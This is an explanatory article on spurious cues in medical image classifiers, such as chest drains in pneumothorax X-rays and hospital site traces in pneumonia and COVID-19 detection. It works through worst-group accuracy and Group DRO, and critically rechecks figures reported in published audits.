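# Spurious cues in medical images as tests of group robustness

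## Spurious cues, groups and worst-group scores

A spurious cue in a medical image is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the collected data but is not evidence of the disease. The usual example is the chest drain (also called a chest tube or thoracic tube) in X-rays of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. A pneumothorax appears on an X-ray as a dark rim without lung markings, and the rim can be very thin. Doctors often treat it by putting a drain through the chest wall to let the air out, and the drain appears on later X-rays as a long bright line. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore contain a drain, so a program that classifies X-rays by that label can do well just by detecting drains.

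Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warned that in an emergency department such a program might clear patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) because they did not yet have a chest drain. A miss also matters most for these patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that an untreated pneumothorax is life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign.

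### How a classifier learns from labelled images

Most image classifiers in medicine are neural networks, which are functions that use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of an image into a probability, such as 0.9 for pneumothorax. The network that Zech and colleagues used had just under seven million weights and took in X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Developers usually start with weights that already work on ordinary photographs and adjust them using medical images.

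The adjustment needs a label for every image. In the largest public collections, software has extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports (report-mined labels), so no one has marked where the disease is on the image. For each image, the training program compares the network's probability with the label and computes a loss, a number that is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and goes through the whole collection many times. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training images. Developers hold back a validation set for choosing settings, such as when to stop training, and a test set for the final score.

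This procedure trains the network only on pixels and a yes-or-no label, so the network can use any feature that lowers the loss, including features outside the lung.

### A worked example

Take an invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays, sorted by whether the patient has a pneumothorax and whether a drain is visible.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 160 (aligned) | 40 (misaligned) | 200 |
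| No pneumothorax | 40 (misaligned) | 760 (aligned) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each of the four inner cells is a group, meaning all images that share one label value and one cue value. Aligned images follow the training-set link between cue and label, so here they have both a drain and a pneumothorax, or neither. Misaligned images go against that link and have only one of the two. The set has 920 aligned and 80 misaligned images. Prevalence, the share of images with the disease, is 20% overall, 80% among images with a drain and 5% among those without.

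One model, a drain detector, finds every drain and predicts pneumothorax whenever it finds one. Another, a lung reader, ignores drains, recognises 85% of pneumothoraces and correctly rules out pneumothorax in 90% of the other patients.

| Group | Images | Drain detector correct | Lung reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 160 | 160 (100%) | 136 (85%) |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 40 | 0 (0%) | 34 (85%) |
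| No pneumothorax, drain | 40 | 0 (0%) | 36 (90%) |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 760 | 760 (100%) | 684 (90%) |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 92% | 89% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 85% |

The drain detector's average accuracy is three percentage points higher than the lung reader's. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst, is 0%, compared with 85% for the lung reader. The drain detector misses all 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, while the lung reader misses six of them.

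In the invented example, 80% of pneumothorax images show a drain, the same share that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in their test images, where a radiologist had marked the drains. Other counts are lower. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used a test set from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in which non-experts had marked drains on 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%. For images without a pneumothorax, they had only machine-generated drain labels. They inspected five images by eye and found that three contained a drain the machine had missed. Five images are too few to give an error rate, but they are reason enough to trust the bottom row of a real table less than the top one.

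### AUROC

Accuracy depends on a cut-off, the probability above which the model's output counts as a yes. Medical papers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

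The drain detector also has a fairly good AUROC. In the invented set, 80% of diseased images and 5% of healthy ones have a drain. The detector therefore ranks the diseased image above the healthy one in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of pairs and ties them in another 23%. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. Its AUROC is 1 on the aligned images alone and 0 on the misaligned images alone, because every healthy misaligned image has a drain and no diseased one does.

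AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones, so it can't be computed for a single group, whose images all share one label. Researchers therefore report accuracy for each group but AUROC for the aligned and misaligned halves. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, did this for a network with standard training on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In their training set, 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others did not, a weaker link than in the invented table. Over ten runs, the mean AUROC was 0.995 on aligned images and 0.226 on misaligned ones. Because 0.226 is far below 0.5, the network mostly ranked healthy patients with a drain above sick patients without one. The test set had only 100 images, and the drain labels came from another classifier, from which Kina and Petersen kept only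 the most confident outputs. That filter probably favoured conspicuous drains, so the gap might well be smaller in an ordinary hospital collection.

Newer and larger networks can have the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) evaluates foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on big image collections for reuse in many tasks. With a simple classifier fitted on top of the frozen network, most of the models did well on small pneumothoraces when a chest tube was present, but none did better than guessing when it was absent. Small pneumothoraces are hard to see, so the failures alone would prove little, but the good scores on images with a tube suggest that the models relied on it.

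### The worst-group objective

We can also use the invented set to follow how standard training comes to rely on the drain. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that has learned only the overall prevalence gives every image a 0.20 probability of pneumothorax, and its average loss is 0.50. If it then learns to detect drains and nothing else, its best outputs are 0.80 for images with a drain and 0.05 for images without. These outputs are well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the average loss falls by almost half, to 0.26. Meanwhile the loss on pneumothorax without a drain rises from 1.61 to 3.00, but that group is only 4% of the images and so has only 4% of the weight in the average.

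A model could also lower the loss by learning to recognise the thin rim of air, but a bright tube is easier to learn. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains more generally that standard training favours a cue that is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the real signal.

The alternative is to train for the worst group instead of the average:

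$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group, P_g for the images x and labels y in that group, and ℓ for the loss. The goal is to choose the weights that make the largest average loss of any group as small as possible.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive this formula by asking what happens if the proportions of the groups change after training. An emergency department, for instance, has far more undrained pneumothoraces among its cases than a ward does. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss on every mixture. This guarantee covers only changes in the proportions,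 so it does not apply if pneumothorax itself looks different on another hospital's scanner.

A low worst-group loss does not make a model good, either. A network that outputs 0.5 for every image is useless for diagnosis, yet its loss is 0.69 in all four groups, lower than the drain detector's worst-group loss of 3.00. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the training method based on the formula, raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for the patients on whom doctors later use the model.

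### From pasted backgrounds to hospital care

The test format comes from natural-image datasets such as Waterbirds. To build it, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land backgrounds. In medical images, the cue instead arises during care, when a doctor treats a patient or a technician takes the picture.

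The best-known results in this format come from Waterbirds, where a network with standard training reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with the same training settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early to keep the network from fitting every training image, average accuracy was similar for the two methods (93.8% for standard training, 93.2% for Group DRO), but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for standard training and 86.0% for Group DRO.

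Results like these do not automatically carry over to hospitals. Because Sagawa and colleagues controlled the pasting, they could give each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. They note that they could not do this for their other datasets, where no one can generate more images of a rare group. Hospitals cannot generate more either, and their rare groups can be very rare. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds and CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from more than one hospital. The smallest training group has 56 of 4,795 images (1.2%) in Waterbirds and 574 of 338,134 (0.2%) in CXRMultisite.

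Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it holds in the training data but not in the test data. This definition fits a pasted background but fits a drain badly. Doctors everywhere put drains into patients with a pneumothorax, so the link may hold at every hospital. Zech and colleagues noted that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use. For medical images, the better test of spuriousness is whether the feature is evidence of the disease itself. A drain is spurious by this test because it is evidence of an earlier diagnosis.

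The most studied cues fall into three families: treatment devices, chiefly the drain; traces of the site, meaning the hospital or dataset an image comes from; and marks on or beside a skin lesion, such as surgical ink, rulers and coloured patches. Zech and colleagues found a site trace when a network picked out the metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray field. The skin marks appear in dermoscopy, which is photography of skin lesions through a magnifier that suppresses surface reflection. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) examined how ink affects a network for recognising melanoma.

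Turning any of these cues into a test takes much the same steps. The first is to find the cue by examining a model's errors, testing the model at another hospital or altering the images. Clinicians then decide whether the cue is spurious or whether the problem is the label the model learns to predict. The next steps are to label each image for the cue, create training and test splits, and choose a score, bearing in mind that worst-group accuracy has limits. Researchers can then compare methods for correcting a model and ask whether a higher score would help any patient.

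## Finding a cue by reading a model's errors: chest drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest drain cue by going through a network's mistakes image by image. They were looking for what they call hidden stratification, where a single label covers several visibly different kinds of case and the model does badly on one kind, but the overall score does not show it. The label "pneumothorax", for example, covers large and small pockets of air, both treated and untreated. They tried three ways to find such subclasses: labelling them in advance, auditing the model's errors, and having an algorithm sort the images into clusters.

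### Three procedures and what each can miss

In schema completion, or labelling in advance, a clinician lists the subclasses that matter and marks them on the test images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detected hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. The method misses any subclass the clinician doesn't think of. A list of pneumothorax sizes and positions will not include "has a drain" unless the clinician was thinking about treatment, and a new treatment can leave a new mark on the images after the list is finished. No hospital has enough radiologist time to label every combination of subclasses.

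An error audit needs no list. A reader goes through the model's false positives and false negatives and looks for anything that appears more often there than among the correct outputs. This takes less work, but it depends on what the reader can recognise. A radiologist would recognise a drain at once but would probably never notice a scanner's noise pattern. The audit can also miss rare subclasses, because a model can fail on nearly every case of a rare condition and still add only a handful of errors to hundreds of others.

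Clustering automates the search by grouping the images according to the network's internal features and flagging any group with an unusual number of errors. Someone still has to look at the flagged images and work out what they have in common. The clusters will not separate the subclass from the rest unless the network's features do.

All three procedures will show some difference between subclasses by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs with 20 classes of five subclasses each. When they shuffled the subclass labels within each class, the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so most of the original variation was not due to chance.

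### The audit, step by step

The audited network was a DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers. Zech (2018) had released it in *reproduce-chexnet* as a public reproduction of CheXNet, a 2017 network that detects 14 findings on chest X-rays. Its images came from the NIH collection ChestX-ray14, which holds 112,120 frontal X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels extracted automatically from radiology reports.

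A radiologist looked through examples of the network's false positives and false negatives for pneumothorax. Pneumothoraces without a chest drain were strikingly common among the missed cases. To check this impression, the radiologist labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set as "chest drain" or "no chest drain". The team expected the network to do better on the images with drains, because there were more of them, the drain was easy to see and their labels were more reliable. They then computed a separate AUROC for each subclass.

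The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 for pneumothorax without one. The overall AUROC was 0.87, close to the published figure for this kind of network, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed a problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, and that precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

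### Checking the figures

These numbers do not quite fit together. If a share *w* of the diseased images have a drain, and both subclasses are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUROC has to be the weighted mean of the two:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-w)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

With *w* = 0.80 this gives 0.91, and rounding cannot explain the difference from the reported 0.87. The 2020 conference version repeats the numbers from the 2019 preprint. It does not explain the mismatch or specify which healthy images the team used for each subclass.

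The team also reported the network's sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces it caught, at a cut-off where it correctly cleared half of the healthy images. This gives a second set of numbers to check. Sensitivity at a common cut-off is also a weighted mean, and an 80% share of drained images again gives the wrong total (0.96 instead of 0.94). The last column below shows the share of drained images that would make each row consistent.

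| | All | Drain | No drain | Drain share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 59% |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 64% |

Allowing for rounding, the AUROCs fit any share from 53% to 65%, and the sensitivities fit any share from 57% to 71%. The non-expert count of 63% that Pedersen and colleagues used for their NIH test set is within both ranges. The two teams may not have used the same test split, and the formula could fail if the two subclasses were compared with different healthy images. Still, the simplest explanation is that the 80% does not describe the test set.

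These numbers may come from an earlier review of the labels. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) took 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and checked whether the finding was visible. For pneumothorax he reports the same three numbers: 80% of the positive cases had drains, 90% of the labels were right overall, and 60% were right among images without a drain. The last two are precisions of the dataset's labels, and the 90% covers all the pneumothorax images, not just those with drains. The later paper doesn't give the cut-off needed to calculate a precision for the network. So the 0.90 and 0.60 probably describe the labels and should not count as evidence of how the network behaves.

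Label errors like these could exaggerate the drain effect. Suppose that 40% of the undrained "pneumothorax" images in the test set show no pneumothorax. A perfect reader would rank the true cases above every healthy image and the mislabelled ones no better than chance, for an AUROC of 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80. The network's 0.77 would then be close to the best possible score, and much of the gap would be label error. The 60% is uncertain because only about ten of the 50 images were undrained, but the objection stands until someone repeats the test with better labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raise the related objection that small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and that radiologists often miss them too. Even a network that ignored drains could therefore do worse on the undrained group.

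### What clustering recovered

The same team asked whether an algorithm could have found the drains without a radiologist. They took the vector of features that the network computes for each image just before its final output and applied k-means, which splits the images into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster centre. They clustered each class's test images separately, using two, three, four and five clusters. For each number of clusters, they kept the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they chose the one whose centres were furthest apart.

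For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A clinician comparing the two clusters would very likely have noticed the difference. But the team already knew to look for drains and used its drain labels to score the clusters, which is an easier test than finding an unknown cue.

The method failed on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. The network had an AUROC of 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall, but the disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, too small a difference to reveal the weakness. The method can also miss small subclasses because of its size rule. Only 38 images in the hip-fracture test showed a subtle fracture, so the rule would have discarded a cluster containing only those images.

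### Repeating the test with better controls

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, trained a DenseNet-121 on the NIH images and got 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.74 without. They report using the same healthy patients for both. So the gap is reproducible, but they used the same report-mined labels, and label error may have inflated their result as well.

A Munich group dealt with both objections by annotating its own images. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent on Artificial Intelligence*, tested CheXNet and a second detector on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Both had learned from public data with labels mined from reports. The test images had new labels for the presence and size of a pneumothorax and for any thoracic tube. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022),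 in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, report that the set has 1,476 X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side, 73% of which show a tube, and 4,782 without a pneumothorax, 13% of which do. Two medical students labelled the images, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases. These labels are a weaker reference than a CT scan, since a pneumothorax can be invisible on an X-ray taken lying down, but they don't depend on what a report happened to mention.

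The size labels allow a check on whether the undrained cases were simply harder. Those cases were not noticeably smaller, since 72% of pneumothoraces under 1 cm had a tube, compared with 76% of those between 1 and 2 cm and 72% of those above 2 cm.

Overall, CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.765 on these images and the other network had 0.704. A program that only detected tubes, without error, would have had an AUROC of (1 + 0.733 − 0.131) / 2 = 0.80, higher than either network.

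Rueckel and colleagues then compared the misaligned images, pneumothorax without a tube against no pneumothorax with a tube. They concluded that the networks' ability to tell the two apart was completely gone. Rudolph and colleagues give CheXNet's AUROCs for this comparison by size: 0.59 for the smallest pneumothoraces, 0.48 for the middle group and 0.55 for the largest. "Completely" is a slight overstatement, because the 95% interval for the smallest group runs from 0.54 to 0.64. On the aligned images, pneumothorax with a tube against no pneumothorax and no tube, the AUROCs were between 0.80 and 0.88. A network that can detect pneumothorax can still have an AUROC near 0.5 on misaligned images if a tube raises its score about as much as a real pneumothorax does.

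I think this is the strongest evidence that these early networks used chest drains as a cue, because it holds with new labels and at every size.

Rudolph and colleagues also ran CheXNet on 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit, none of which showed a tube or other foreign material. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for the pooled reading of radiology residents and 0.84 for residents from other specialties. Some of that shortfall may come from the change of hospital rather than the absence of tubes.

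A commercial product gave the opposite result. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, which was trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. Three chest radiologists read each of the 2,557 test studies, with access to any later images and CT reports. For simple pneumothorax (the kind that does not push the heart and windpipe to one side), the AUROC was 0.981 on all studies and 0.986 on those without a drain. The model must have been using something other than drains in the studies that had none.

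Seah and colleagues credit the detailed labels. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, came in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup they tested that was missing from the 124 labels. That fits their explanation, but X-rays of patients lying down are harder to read anyway. There were only 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The manufacturer paid for the study and employed most of its authors, although one author, Oakden-Rayner, had no stake in the company. The study gives no separate result for patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, the group in which a drain would cause false alarms.

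### Looking for the cue inside the network

Murali and colleagues also proposed a way to find a cue without guessing the subclass first. For each image, they measured the prediction depth, which is the earliest layer after which the prediction stops changing. To get a prediction from a middle layer, they found the training images with the most similar features at that layer and took the majority label. Pneumothorax is hard even for radiologists to detect, so a network whose prediction stops changing within the first few layers is probably using an easier cue.

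On the NIH images, the number of predictions that settled at each layer peaked at layers 4 and 40, and these peaks appeared after one pass through the training data. Heat maps of the regions behind the predictions showed drains and other irrelevant marks. Predictions settled at an average depth of 53 when all the diseased patients had a drain and 75 when none did. Developers can use the method to detect that something is suspicious, but they still have to read the heat maps to find out what. A cue that is no easier to learn than the disease would not produce an early peak.

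Pedersen and colleagues found the effect of drains in the last blocks of a network. They studied MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and the text of reports, after *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) had reported that six models of this family did better on X-rays with drains than without. They froze MedCLIP's image network and attached 17 linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict the diagnosis from the features at one depth. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its probabilities from 0.5. On the NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 of 16 blocks, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among healthy images, it was higher for those with a drain than for those without.

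They take the late rise as a sign of a localised cue, because a red square pasted into images had also shown up late in earlier experiments. This evidence is thin because confidence also rose late for undrained pneumothoraces, and distance from 0.5 does not show whether a healthy patient with a drain got a high or low probability. Murali and colleagues used a different network and measure, so the two results need not conflict, but together they give no rule for the depth at which a drain should appear.

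The MedCLIP study reports similar AUROCs with drains (0.840) and without (0.812), but this small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP does not rely on drains. The original audit compared both groups of pneumothorax images with the same healthy images. The MedCLIP study cannot have done this, because 63% of its pneumothorax images had drains, which would make the overall AUROC 0.830 rather than the reported 0.839. It evidently compared drained images with drained healthy images, and undrained with undrained. In that comparison, a model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. The drain labels on the healthy images are also doubtful, since an automated labeller marked 46% of the healthy NIH test images as drained, against 13% in the hand-labelled Munich set.

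Some of the study's other groups are too small to support any conclusion. For pneumothorax in PadChest, a Spanish collection, Pedersen and colleagues split the test images by scanner manufacturer. One manufacturer's group had 10,966 healthy images and four with a pneumothorax. The AUROC for that group was 0.852, with no confidence interval because there were too few positives. Moving one of the four positives from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.25.

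## Finding a cue by changing the hospital: tokens and site traces

An error audit is unlikely to reveal how one hospital's films differ from another's. Developers can look for these differences by training a network on one hospital's films and testing it on another's. If the score falls, they check whether a network can tell from the image alone which hospital it came from. Such site traces matter when the disease is more common at one hospital than another, because knowing the hospital then helps a network guess the diagnosis.

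### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia, a lung infection that appears on X-rays as hazy white patches. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
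| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Differences between the patients explain part of this gap. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels probably explain some of it too, since the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

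The team trained one DenseNet-121 on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images on one side of the split between training and test, and used Indiana only for testing. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
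| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network's AUC fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell by 0.085 at NIH. Neither fell significantly at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network there is 0.644 to 0.807, so a loss as large as the one at Mount Sinai could easily have gone undetected.

Oddly, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher on the pooled test set, with an AUROC of 0.931, than on either hospital alone. This is possible because the pooled set includes pairs of images from different hospitals. By the counts for the whole collections, 73% of all pairs match a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from NIH. A program given only the hospital would rank all of these correctly, tie on another 25% and get 2% wrong, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured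 0.861 for a trivial model of this kind, which ignored the images.

The same counts show how far the network relied on the hospital. Suppose it ranked every cross-hospital pair in that 73% correctly and ranked pairs from the same hospital as well as it did in the separate tests. Its AUROC would be

$$0.731 + 0.184\times 0.805 + 0.068\times 0.733 = 0.929,$$

almost exactly the reported score. The network could hardly have done this by reading the lungs, given how often it misranked pairs from the same hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, which may have made some of the cross-hospital pairs easier.

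Pooling inflated the internal score. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana does not show that pooling hurt performance there, since 0.815 is the highest Indiana score of the three networks, although the intervals overlap.

### Identifying the hospital from the image

The team then trained a network to identify which hospital system each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

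Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department is also a potential cue. The researchers could explain the network's accuracy only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images carried distinctive text and were stored with inverted greys, so that air appeared white.

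To find which parts of an image revealed the hospital, the researchers used the network's last layer of image features, a 7 by 7 grid, and computed the probability of "NIH" from each square's features alone. Across 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares each gave a probability of at least 95%. Because so many squares contributed, they had to subtract the average to see which ones stood out on a single image. On some images, the strongest region was then the metal token in the corner that marks the patient's left or right side.

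These maps became the well-known evidence that networks use the token, but they support a narrower claim because they come from the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not test how removing the tokens changed the pneumonia score. They also state that the network did not need the token, since most squares were informative without it. Even that is not certain, because each square in the last layer of a DenseNet-121 draws on pixels from a much wider area, so a token can influence squares that do not contain it. A network can certainly identify the site from the image, but it is an inference that the token links the site to the pneumonia prediction.

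### Changing the prevalence

Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to determine whether a network uses the site to predict pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with a pneumonia prevalence of 5% in each set. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Mixtures like these can also serve as training sets for comparing correction methods.

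| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The "hospital alone" column is calculated from the prevalences. It gives the AUROC of a program that knew only the hospital, assuming the test images had the same mix. As that value rose, the network's internal AUROC rose too, from 0.739 to as much as 0.899, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence. Since the sets were built to differ only in prevalence, this is good evidence that the networks used the site.

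The evidence that imbalance harms performance at a new hospital is weaker. The Indiana scores fall as the imbalance grows, but the interval for the worst network (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819). The published tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, so they show that the internal gain did not carry over, but not that an unbalanced mix makes a network worse elsewhere.

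### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. The two misaligned groups, as defined in the drain example, are then empty. Group DRO therefore has no images in those groups to give more weight to, and a test set built the same way cannot expose the problem.

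In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors the same way to see what they learn. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with negatives from ChestX-ray14. Their second, which was meant to be cleaner, combined positives from hospitals in the region of Valencia, Spain, with negatives from PadChest, an older collection from one hospital in the same region.

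Networks trained on either dataset did well on held-out images from that dataset and badly on the other. The team reported that networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance. They then tested whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler networks had the same gap, and so did networks trained to predict COVID-19 alone instead of several findings at once. Some patients with a positive swab have normal lungs, so the team also tried counting Valencia images as positive only where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

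Heat maps for the disease detector often highlighted the left-right markers, along with the image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues went further than Zech and colleagues by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. They compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold, and only four of the random swaps raised them as much. The marker swap also lowered the odds for the positive image by a factor of about 280, more than any random swap did. This is direct evidence that a marker can drive a diagnosis, although it comes from one pair of images and an extreme training set. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

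The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The altered images had different markers and borders, but their lungs were also hazier or clearer in the way a radiologist would expect. So the data also contained real signs of the disease that a network could learn.

The study ends by warning that testing at a new hospital can miss some spurious cues. A network can identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, at hospitals it was not trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a detector can use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine disease signs account for only a minority of their detectors' performance. They reason that half was lost on external data and that some of the rest must be confounded too.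 The second claim is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest was confounded.

Some of these cues are invisible to a person reading the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one known shortcut and checked whether they could separate positive from negative images. Image sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists. Neither was a shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues took their Valencia positives. The two results are compatible, because the problem in DeGrave and colleagues' dataset came from combining those positives with negatives from elsewhere.

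### The public X-ray collections in 2025

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) repeated the exercise on four collections that much research still uses: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. They trained seven types of network on each collection to recognise six labels, including pneumothorax, pneumonia and "no finding". They kept only X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back, so that beam direction could not act as a cue. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven networks.

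| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

They also trained a network to identify which of four collections an image came from. It recognised essentially every image from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and 90% of those from CheXpert. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Site traces are as easy to detect in these collections as they were in 2018.

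Site cues probably explain less of the losses in the table than they seem to. Each network trained on a single collection, so the collection was the same for every training image and could not predict the label. A network can pick up other cues within one hospital, such as the department, but these networks could not use the cue that inflated the pooled pneumonia score.

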